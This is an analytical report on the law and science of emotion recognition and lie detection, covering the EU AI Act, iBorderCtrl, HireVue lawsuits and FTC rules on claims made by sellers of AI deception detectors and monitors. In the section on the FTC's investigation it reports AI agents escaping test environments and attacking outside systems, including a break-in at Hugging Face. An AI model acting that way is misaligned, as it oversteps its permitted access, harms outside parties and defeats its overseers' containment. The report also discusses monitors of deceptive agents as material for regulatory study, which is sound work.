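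Posed photographs are also unreliable ground truth for what people feel. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, point out that research has traditionally relied on posed faces, and that researchers have confused what people feel with how others interpret their expressions. An actor who looks angry may not be angry. Software trained on such pictures may learn well which faces observers call angry, and its developer can report high accuracy without testing whether anyone felt anger.

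Defenders of the technology reply that critics have tested too crude a theory. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 study, criticizes earlier research for mostly using small samples and looking for six standard expressions. It recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to 2,185 emotive videos, and found at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience. The facial reactions to each video predicted, with what the researchers call remarkable accuracy, how people on average said it made them feel. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across the cultures, although expressions in Japan were often subtler.

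This is serious evidence that faces carry information about feelings. But the predictions were of averages across many viewers, and the same study found high variability between individuals. A film studio could use such averages to learn whether audiences find a scene sad, but they are less useful to a recruiter judging one applicant from one recording.

Another reply is that software can use more than the face. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe a continuing scientific debate and argue for studying how the whole body moves in context. That research may lead to better products, but it gives little support to products that score only the face. Sellers of lie detection also have the polygraph's old problem of inferring a lie from an emotion, which reading fear more accurately would not solve.

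### The European ban at work and in education

The EU adopted its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, in 2024. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025) dates the start of the ban to 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved guidelines on how it interprets the ban, though these do not bind the courts. The maximum fine for a breach is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

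Lawmakers explained the ban in the Act's preamble. They had serious concerns about the science and listed its main shortcomings as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", terms close to those Barrett and colleagues had used. They also cited the imbalance of power at work and in education, and the technology's intrusiveness.

The Commission interprets the workplace broadly. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the ban covers recruitment and probation as well as ordinary employment. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives the example of a call centre, which may not use webcams or voice recognition to track its employees' anger but may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions.

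Software that infers emotions from written text alone falls outside the ban. The Commission derives this exception from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, not from Article 5(1)(f) itself. Under that definition, the system must infer a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as the face, the voice or the way someone walks. Typing rhythm is biometric data, so an employer that used AI to find signs of anger in its employees' keystrokes would break the law. Looking for anger in the wording of the same messages would not break this particular rule, because the wording is not biometric data.

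The distinction is a reasonable reading of the Act, but it has little to do with accuracy. The objections to reading faces give no reason to think that software detects emotions more accurately from text. Text analysis in hiring may still fall under the Act's separate rules for recruitment software.

The exceptions for safety and medical use are narrow. The Commission accepts the safety exception only for protecting life or health, so an employer cannot invoke it to prevent theft or fraud. The EU is stricter here than the United States, where the 1988 Act lets employers use the polygraph to investigate a theft. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring of employees' stress. Software that detects pain or fatigue, for example in a pilot, is outside the ban because the AI Act classifies these as physical states, not emotions.

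It is less clear whether the prohibition covers workplace lie detectors. The prohibition refers only to emotions, while the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also includes intentions. The seller of a product that labels answers "deceptive" could therefore argue that lying is not an emotion. That argument would be weak if the product relied on signs of fear or embarrassment, as many such products do, but to rebut it, a regulator would need to know how the software assigns the label.

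None of these restrictions apply to using an AI deception detector on a language model, because a model is not a natural person and neither its text nor its activations are biometric data.

### Polygraphs in policing and migration

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally lawful in the EU, but the Act classes it as high-risk and places extra duties on sellers and users. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use it have also had to inform the people exposed to it, except in some criminal investigations.

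The high-risk list, Annex III, separately includes AI systems that authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" in law enforcement and in migration, asylum and border control. These entries apply only where other EU or national law permits the use, so the listing itself does not authorise it. Where the law permits it, the seller must manage risks, keep technical documentation that includes evidence of accuracy, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The authority must assign trained people to that oversight and monitor how the system performs.

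These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards and other support ready first. Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

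| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to permitted emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition, and for polygraphs in policing and migration | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the new date for Annex III systems, and Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists law enforcement among the uses affected. The Omnibus also added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, shows that they concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The ban on inferring emotions still covers only work and education.

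A police force that wants to try an AI polygraph in December 2026 must therefore comply with data protection law, fundamental rights and its own national rules, but it has a year before the Act's high-risk duties begin. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing and border management as well as at work and in education, but the final ban, which it negotiated with national governments, left out policing and border management.

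### The iBorderCtrl project

Between 2016 and 2019, the EU gave about €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a research project on faster border checks that included automated lie detection. It planned trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before setting out, a traveller would sit at a webcam while an animated border guard asked questions, such as what was in their suitcase. Software would analyse small facial movements for signs of deception and produce a risk score, which border guards could use to decide whom to check more closely.

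In an early laboratory test, the project's researchers had 32 volunteers play truthful or deceptive travellers and reported an accuracy of about 75%. The sample was small, and none of the volunteers risked missing a flight or being refused asylum. In 2019 a journalist for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered honestly, but it classified four of her 16 answers as false.

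Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The EU agency that managed the grant withheld much of the material, citing the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved, and Breyer sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. It found that the agency should have given more access to material on general legal and ethical questions, but it let the agency withhold information about the technology. The judges thought the project's duty to publish its results would satisfy the public's interest in them. Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023.

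The case concerned access to documents, so no court ruled on whether the lie detector worked or whether its use was lawful. The project ended without the EU adopting the system at its borders. If a company offered the same product to a border force today, the AI Act would classify it as high-risk but not ban it. The litigation also showed that public funding did not give the public a right to see how the detector worked. A government that wants such evidence made public would do better to require publication in the grant or purchase contract than to rely on later requests for documents.

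### HireVue and facial analysis

HireVue, an American company, sells software for recorded job interviews. Applicants answer set questions on camera, and the company's algorithms can score the recordings for the employer. For several years, the scores were based on facial movements as well as speech.

In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate HireVue. EPIC argued that the company had deceived the public by denying that it used facial recognition. The dispute was partly about the term's meaning, since many people use it only for software that identifies a person, while EPIC also applied it to the analysis of facial expressions. EPIC also argued that HireVue unfairly scored applicants with secret algorithms of unproven accuracy, which the applicants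 could not examine or challenge.

The FTC never announced any action against HireVue, but in January 2021 the company said it had stopped putting facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020 and would remove it from older ones as they came up for review. It said its language analysis had improved so much that visual data added little to its predictions, and that the small benefit was not worth the public concern.

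It is hard to say how much the complaint contributed. The company's explanation is plausible, but in giving it the company also admitted that employers had gained very little from scoring people's faces. EPIC obtained no ruling that would bind a competitor. HireVue continued to assess what applicants said. The EU's ban on inferring emotions does not cover that method as long as the software considers only the words.

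### Baker v. CVS Health

Massachusetts bans employers from giving lie detector tests to employees or applicants, and it defines these tests more broadly than federal law does. The definition covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used with the claim that it helps detect deception, verify truthfulness or assess a person's honesty. Employers must also print a notice of the ban on every job application. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue.

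Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS in about January 2021, took a HireVue interview and was not hired. He sued in a Massachusetts state court in April 2023, according to The Boston Globe's *A Milton resident's lawsuit against CVS raises questions* (2023), and the case later moved to federal court. In his *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), Baker argued that the interview was a lie detector test and that CVS had failed to print the notice.

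Baker relied heavily on HireVue's marketing, which said that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection, screen out embellishers". HireVue's sample questions included what integrity meant to the applicant and what they would do if they saw someone cheating. The complaint also alleged that HireVue sent the recordings to Affectiva, a company that analyses facial and vocal expressions, before giving employers a score. That allegation would have needed proof, because HireVue was already withdrawing facial analysis by January 2021.

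CVS asked the court to dismiss only the claim about the missing notice, arguing that applicants could not sue over it. It did not contest, at that stage, that Baker had adequately described an illegal lie detector test. In February 2024 Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss the claim because she found that the statute plainly allowed such suits (FindLaw, *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*).

CVS had also argued that Baker lacked standing, meaning that he had not suffered the concrete injury needed to sue in federal court. Judge Saris replied that Baker had been denied information the law entitled him to and had taken part in the interview as a result. The notice would not have told him that a HireVue interview was a lie detector test, but it would have "primed him to view the interview more critically". She added that applicants who never took the interview might be in a different position.

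CVS and Baker settled in July 2024, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), so the judge never decided whether an AI video interview is a lie detector test. JD Supra's *Compliance Check* reports that the terms were confidential.

Federal judge Brian Murphy came closer to the question in October 2025, when he dismissed the lie detector claim in Saint Cyr v. JPMorgan Chase, another case about a HireVue interview. According to Fisher Phillips' *When is AI use in Massachusetts illegal*, Murphy found that the applicant had shown the interview could serve as a lie detector test, but had not plausibly alleged that the bank used it as one. The applicant appealed, and the appeal judges seemed doubtful about his case at a July 2026 hearing, according to *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026).

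Other applicants have had mixed results. Manganis (2026) reported in *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* that in February 2026 a judge dismissed a claim against AT&T, rejecting the argument that an instruction to answer honestly turns a job assessment into a lie detector test. The same month, Judge William Young allowed a claim against Amazon over a questionnaire about working style, even though the claim did not depend on a camera or facial analysis. HR Dive reported that the applicant had pointed to Amazon's statement that it "uses mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including attempts to fabricate.

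Applicants who complain only about the missing notice have a weaker case. *Job applicants can't sue over lie detector violation* (New England Biz Law Update, 2025) reports that a state judge dismissed claims against Nike, Bloomingdale's, Warby Parker and Walmart because none of the companies used lie detector tests, so the missing notice had done applicants no real harm.

These cases show the strength and the weakness of a law that depends on a test's purpose. The statute covers tests that merely purport to detect lies, so an applicant does not have to prove that the software can do so, which would be difficult. But an employer can lawfully use the same software to measure something else, such as communication skills. Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, tells them to avoid sellers that use phrases such as "deception detection" and "honesty scoring", and to ask existing suppliers to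 change their wording. Some sellers will presumably stop making claims they could never support, which benefits buyers. Others may keep scoring honesty under another name, which applicants will find harder to prove.

### Weak science, unequal power and intrusion

The United Kingdom has relied on existing data protection law instead of a specific ban. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, warned organisations to assess the risks before using technology that analyses emotions from signals such as facial expressions, gaze, heartbeat or skin moisture. Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner, said that these products "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The office was worried about discrimination and said it had not yet seen any such technology that complied with data protection law. A regulator can issue a warning like this quickly and without new legislation,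 but a company that disagrees can carry on until the regulator brings a case.

Bonner's main objection was scientific, and a seller could in principle answer it with better evidence. That objection cannot explain why EU law bans the use of software to read emotions from employees' faces but permits its use on travellers under conditions, since any inaccuracy would affect both groups equally.

Unequal power explains more about which uses were banned. Job applicants are rarely free to refuse an interview, and pupils cannot easily leave school, so their consent means little, whereas customers can usually hang up. But asylum seekers have less power than almost any job applicant, and the AI Act's preamble acknowledges both the vulnerability of migrants and the imbalance of power in policing. Lawmakers used those facts to justify extra duties for the authorities, but used the same kind of fact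 to justify a ban at work. National governments wanted to keep the tools available for security, an argument based on how useful the tools might be rather than how well they work.

The objection to intrusion, unlike the others, grows stronger as the technology improves. An employer that could accurately read every employee's feelings would be more intrusive than one whose software guessed. This concern also fits the EU's distinction between biometric data and text, since people choose their words more deliberately than their expressions. Massachusetts lawmakers drew no such distinction and included written examinations in their ban.

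A regulator who restricts a detector because the science is weak should be prepared to reconsider when the evidence improves, but a restriction based on power or privacy can stand even if the detector becomes accurate. Of these three objections, the scientific one applies most directly to tools that test AI models, because a model is not an applicant who needs the job. The objections about power and privacy apply again when the tool also processes information about people. For example, a transcript judge that monitors a coding agent may process everything an employee typed to the agent, and an employer could use those records to assess the employee's honesty as well as the agent's.

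## Working out what a claim promises and which law reaches it

The laws on polygraphs and emotion recognition do not cover a tool that tests only an AI model, but general laws against misleading advertising do. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all have such laws, so their regulators can act without new legislation. It is often harder to establish what the seller promised than to find a law that applies.

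### Five kinds of claim

Imagine a company that sells businesses a monitor for their AI agents. The headline on its home page is "The future of trust", and below it the company makes five claims, each of a different kind:

- a numerical rate: "Catches 96% of AI lies"
- a general capability: "Detects deception in any agent"
- a comparison: "More accurate than every other AI lie detector"
- a certificate: a badge that reads "Certified Honest AI 2026"
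- an assurance of outcome: "Deploy agents that are verified aligned"

The company explains in small type at the foot of the page that it measured the 96% figure on instructed lies, which are false answers it had told a model to give. A regulator can start by saving everything a buyer would see, including the small type, and rewriting each claim as a sentence specific enough to test.

A buyer who reads "Catches 96% of AI lies" will expect the monitor to flag about 96 of every 100 lies that the buyer's agents tell. To support that, the seller needs a test with sound ground truth, on models and tasks like the buyer's, at the threshold the product uses. The seller also needs the false alarm rate from the same test, and enough cases to make the figure precise. A company that catches 24 lies out of 25 can report 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to nearly 100%. The test described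 in the small type supports a narrower claim, that the monitor flagged 96% of the false answers one model gave when told to.

The claim "Detects deception in any agent" contains no number, so the seller might argue that catching a single lie makes it true. By that standard, even the voice stress programs in the Oklahoma jail detected lying, although they did little better than chance. A reasonable buyer expects the product to catch deception often enough to be worth paying for, and to distinguish it from mistakes. To support the claim, the seller would need test results that cover lies, concealment and honest errors. The word "any" also extends the claim to models the seller has never tested.

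A claim that a product outperforms its rivals implies a head-to-head test. The seller should have run its own product and the current versions of its rivals on the same cases, with thresholds set to give similar false alarm rates. If it tested only three of a dozen rivals, it can claim only to have beaten those three.

A buyer who sees the badge will assume that an independent organisation has tested for honesty and that the certificate is still valid. The regulator should ask for the certificate and the standard behind it, and ask which version of the product the assessor examined and what commercial ties, if any, the assessor has to the seller. The standard may have no honesty requirement, or a weaker one than the badge suggests. For example, a company that displayed an AIUC-1 certificate under the words "honest AI" would be claiming more than the audit covered.

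"Verified aligned" is the most ambitious of the five. A buyer would take it to mean that someone has checked that the agent pursues its operator's goals and will keep doing so when nobody is watching. No existing test can establish that. A seller can instead support a dated account of what a tester tried and what happened, such as "attempted no sabotage in 400 staged tasks in June 2026".

### Puffery, opinion and implied claims

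"The future of trust" is puffery, an exaggeration too vague for anyone to rely on. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said it generally does not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. EU consumer law makes a similar allowance for statements that advertisers do not mean literally.

Context can turn a vague phrase into a factual claim. A company once argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the company had also grossly exaggerated what the antenna could do, and the phrase would have made those claims more believable. Similarly, "AI you can trust" might be harmless above a photograph of an office, but beside a detection rate it helps persuade the buyer that the rate is good.

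Calling a claim an opinion does not always protect it either. The FTC can act if the seller does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents the expertise or evidence behind it. "Our researchers believe this agent is aligned" therefore implies that they had some reasonable basis for their belief.

An express claim is one the seller states outright, and an implied claim is one a reasonable reader would infer. The five claims on the imaginary page are all express, but by placing the badge next to "verified aligned," the company also implies that the certifier did the verifying. More subtly, a reseller that printed Apollo Research's promise to detect deception next to Apollo's 93% figure for high-severity failures would imply a 93% detection rate for deception, which Apollo has not claimed.

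### The FTC's deception test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was deceived.

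The FTC judges whether an interpretation of a claim is reasonable by the knowledge of the group the seller is addressing. It would assess a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. A seller could therefore quote an AUROC of 0.95 to machine-learning engineers without explaining it, but the same figure in a brochure for purchasing managers would probably mislead, because many of them would read it as 95% accuracy. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if most buyers understood the claim correctly, as long as a significant minority did not.

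The FTC considers the whole advertisement, but it does not assume that people read all of it. Accurate text elsewhere in the advertisement may not make up for a false headline, and small print often fails to correct a misleading claim. Even the truth told before the sale may come too late if a deceptive claim first attracted the buyer. The small type on the imaginary page is therefore a weak defence, and a technical report that buyers receive after signing up would be a weaker one.

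Materiality is usually easy to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it presumes the same of information about a product's purpose, safety, effectiveness or cost. Claims about how well a product detects deception plainly concern its effectiveness, so the presumption covers them.

Deception detectors don't fit the part of the policy that favours restraint. The FTC looks closely before bringing a case over a cheap product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who misleads customers will lose their repeat business. A detector's customer can notice false alarms, but will rarely learn about a lie that both they and the monitor missed. A poor detector that seldom flags anything could therefore keep its customers for years.

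### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's substantiation policy requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they publish it. A company that lacks one has broken the law even if the claim later proves true, so the FTC does not have to prove that a detector fails. A regulator can therefore begin by asking what evidence the seller had when the claim appeared, which is much easier than testing the product.

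If the seller mentions its evidence, it must have at least what it mentions. "Tests prove that our monitor catches 96% of lies" requires tests that prove it. Where the advertisement does not indicate any particular level of support, the FTC weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining evidence
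- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

These factors point in different directions for deception detectors. A false claim can have severe consequences if a bank relies on the monitor to supervise an agent that moves money, and much milder ones if a researcher uses it to sort transcripts for reading. Truthful claims help businesses that run agents choose between monitors. Staged tests are fairly cheap, but tests on real deception are expensive because ground truth is hard to obtain. If a regulator demanded the most expensive evidence for every claim, companies with useful but imperfect tools might stop describing them at all. It makes more sense to match the required evidence to the claim, so that a seller with only staged tests may advertise staged results, and one that promises to catch lies in a customer's own system must have tested its tool under conditions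 close to those.

The FTC will consider evidence that a seller gathered after making a claim, but only to help decide whether a case is worth bringing, whether a gap in the earlier evidence matters in practice, and how broad an order should be. Later evidence cannot replace the evidence the seller should have had before making the claim. Approval from an industry's self-regulatory body does not automatically protect a seller either, which matters because companies in this market advertise certification under private standards.

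### When the buyer is a business

Businesses buy most deception detectors, and American law can treat a business as a deceived consumer, as in the FTC's recent case against Cox Media Group. The company and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold small businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening". According to the FTC, the firms said that AI would pick out relevant conversations from people's smart devices, with those people's consent, and use them to target local advertisements. The FTC alleged that the firms collected no voice data and instead resold email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

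The FTC (2026) finalised its orders against the three firms on 27 August. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, for a total of $930,000 (DiResta 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The orders also forbid the firms from misrepresenting the features of their marketing services, their use of voice data and people's consent to it, or their ability to target particular places.

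The Cox case was not unusual. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases since 2024 over false or unsupported claims about AI. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. But Cox was an easy case because, according to the FTC, the advertised technology did not exist. Claims about a detector that works a little are harder to challenge as false, so a case against its seller would probably depend on a lack of substantiation, as did the FTC's case against Workado over its software for detecting AI-written text.

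The FTC also accused the two smaller firms of giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" of deception by supplying marketing material that misled Cox's customers. The same theory could apply to a detector company that writes misleading copy for its resellers, or to a certifier that issues a badge whose wording its audit does not support. But the theory has limits. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, concluding that a tool is not illegal merely because a customer might misuse it.

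According to DiResta, the FTC is now taking less action against AI tools themselves but still acting against false claims about them. This follows the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the government told the FTC to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation. For now, the FTC is more likely to act against a seller of deception detectors over its advertising than over how its customers use the product.

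The FTC's power to obtain money is weaker than the Cox settlement suggests. DLA Piper points out that if the firms had not settled, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court before it could seek money for their customers.

### British and European law

British and European law treats consumers and businesses separately, so a regulator there has to establish who saw the claim before choosing a law.

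| | Claims to consumers | Claims to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The same |
| United Kingdom | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 |
| European Union | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) | Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive (2006) |

In the UK, the difference between misleading consumers and misleading businesses is largely in how the law is enforced. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. When advertising misleads businesses, the authority or local trading standards officers must go to court. The Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded body, offers a quicker route. Its code covers advertisements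 aimed at businesses as well as the public, and requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The Advertising Standards Authority can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot fine the advertiser.

Under both EU directives, a court or authority can require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The consumer directive also bans certain practices, such as displaying a quality mark without authorisation or falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. A fake "Certified Honest AI" badge would therefore be illegal on a consumer app without proof that it misled anyone. If only businesses saw the badge, someone would have to show that it was likely to deceive them. Member states may protect businesses more strongly than the 2006 directive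 requires, and Germany lets competitors and trade associations sue over misleading advertising to consumers or businesses.

The EU rules on comparisons apply to both audiences. An advertiser that compares its product with a competitor's must do so objectively, on features that are relevant, representative and verifiable. The claim "more accurate than every other AI lie detector" would break these rules if the seller had based it on a test set that nobody else could check.

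A single certificate can fall under both sets of rules. When a certifier sells an audit to a property website, business-to-business rules apply. If the website then shows the badge to people looking for a flat, consumer law applies to what the badge leads them to believe, and the website may be liable for it.

### Investors and competitors

Securities law applies when a company makes its claim to investors. In the United States, a company may not make a materially false or misleading statement in connection with the purchase or sale of its securities, whether it is listed or a private start-up raising money. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were completing by hand. A start-up that showed investors an invented detection rate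 would run the same risk, even if it never advertised to customers.

These rules can also apply to the companies that use detectors. Anthropic, which is preparing to list its shares, warned in its prospectus that AI agents raise significant and unpredictable legal risks, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. If a developer said in a prospectus that it had verified its models as aligned, investors who bought the shares and lost money could sue. Under US law, they would not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them, as they generally must for statements made elsewhere.

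A competitor can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark law. It must show likely harm to its own sales or reputation, so ordinary customers cannot sue under the Act. It must also generally prove that the claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can act against a claim because it lacks evidence. If an advertiser claims that tests prove something, however, the competitor need only show that the tests do not prove it.

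Rival detector companies have the skill to run those tests, and a regulator with few technical staff may welcome their help. But they are less likely to challenge an exaggeration the whole industry uses. If every seller advertises "deception detection" based on tests with instructed lies, none has much reason to bring a case.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation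 began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The FTC followed up on 14 October by sending Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Curi's source said the FTC wanted marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. With both kinds of records, FTC staff can compare what each company told customers with what it knew.

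The investigation also extends to organisations that test AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it covers METR, a nonprofit research group that both companies have used to investigate security incidents independently. Curi reported that the FTC would send demands to third-party AI organisations later and planned to make senior executives testify. METR's nonprofit status matters because the FTC generally cannot bring deception cases against genuine nonprofits, although it can demand documents from them. It can bring such cases against commercial testers and certifiers.

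None of this means that the FTC suspects anyone of making false claims about detecting deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is concerned about the companies' safety but, Walker reported, also believes that AI firms are trying to frighten the public into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC confirmed the October subpoenas but declined to comment further. The agency had announced no charges by early December.

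State governments can act separately under their own consumer protection laws. Many of these laws allow penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot obtain under section 5. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court in September for a temporary injunction against the company over its safety measures. The group's suit concerns safety in general, but a claim that a chatbot is safe assures an outcome, as "verified aligned" does. If a court decided what evidence the safety claim requires, its ruling would also guide sellers of alignment verification.

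### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to extend its deception policy to what AI systems tell their users. It did so under an executive order requesting an explanation of how section 5 applies when developers change their models' outputs to comply with state law (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026).

The agency argues in *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that AI companies have marketed their systems as giving the best answer they can, so users reasonably expect them to aim for accuracy. It says a company that secretly steers a model towards some other objective may be deceiving those users, even if the company is trying to comply with a state law such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The company could avoid the problem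 by telling users clearly what its model aims to do, but disclosing this in its terms of service or small print would not be enough.

The deception at issue is the company's, so the FTC would not have to decide whether a model can lie. A wrong answer is not in itself a violation. But the proposal could still affect deception detectors. DiResta notes that, in the FTC's view, a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely its AI system is to be wrong. That could apply to a company that sells a transcript judge, which is itself an AI system, and understates how often it raises false alarms. Detectors might also be used as evidence if someone accused a developer of training a model to withhold answers it had learned and offered a probe's score as proof. A court would then have to decide whether the probe was reliable, as courts have had to do with the polygraph.

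Critics objected mainly to a government agency judging accuracy. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". They urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers. The R Street Institute, a think tank, shares the FTC's concern about conflicting state AI laws, but its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) warned against "algorithmic speech policing" because the FTC would have to decide which outputs reflected an undisclosed ideology. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, made the more technical objection that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means for those systems.

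These objections are strongest where people disagree about the right answer, as they do on many political questions. They are much weaker against a case over a detector's advertised error rate, because a test can show that the rate is wrong without anyone settling a political dispute. R Street itself accepts that governments should enforce general laws against fraud.

The consultation closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal when DiResta analysed it on 19 August. Even a final version would bind companies less than a regulation, since a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* points out. A regulator can challenge a misleading detection rate without the statement, because the FTC's existing policies on deception and substantiation already cover such claims.

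## What enforcement against false detection claims has required

The closest precedents for a case over an AI deception detector involve a detector of AI-written text, a weapon scanner, facial recognition software and a tool that summarises medical records. In each case a regulator objected to the company's claims about the product's performance, and the company settled. The settlements show what evidence regulators have asked for and how little most paying customers got back.

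### Workado's claim of 98% accuracy

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold software that highlighted sentences likely written by a chatbot. Marketers and students could check a limited amount of text for free or, from September 2023 to August 2024, pay $49 a month for unlimited use. The company advertised that the detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in some places, whether the text came from ChatGPT, Claude or Bard. It also said the training material included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

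According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's product used a free model that students in Norway had developed for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado did not train it itself. The students trained the model to spot machine-written academic text, using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They also tested it on other kinds of text and published the results. Workado relied on the result for academic text and never tested the detector on the kind of marketing copy its customers submitted.

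The students' best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing outside academia was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general content, and one of its officials said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the detection rate for AI-written text, not the overall accuracy. If half of the test set was human writing, and both figures came from the same test, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human writing, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. That would make it much better than a coin toss, even though it missed nearly half of the AI-written text. Regulators bringing such cases should take care not to report a detection rate as overall accuracy.

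The FTC brought a single count, alleging that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or was unsubstantiated when Workado made it. The FTC did not need to run its own tests, because the students had already published results that undermined the advertisement. A regulator investigating a deception detector could start the same way, by finding out who developed the method and comparing their test material with what customers will use it on.

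### The terms of the Workado order

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, allows Workado to make claims about how well a product detects AI-generated content only if they are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado must have that evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim. The evidence must also be timely, so a test on text from a 2023 chatbot might not support an advertisement about detecting text from a 2026 one.

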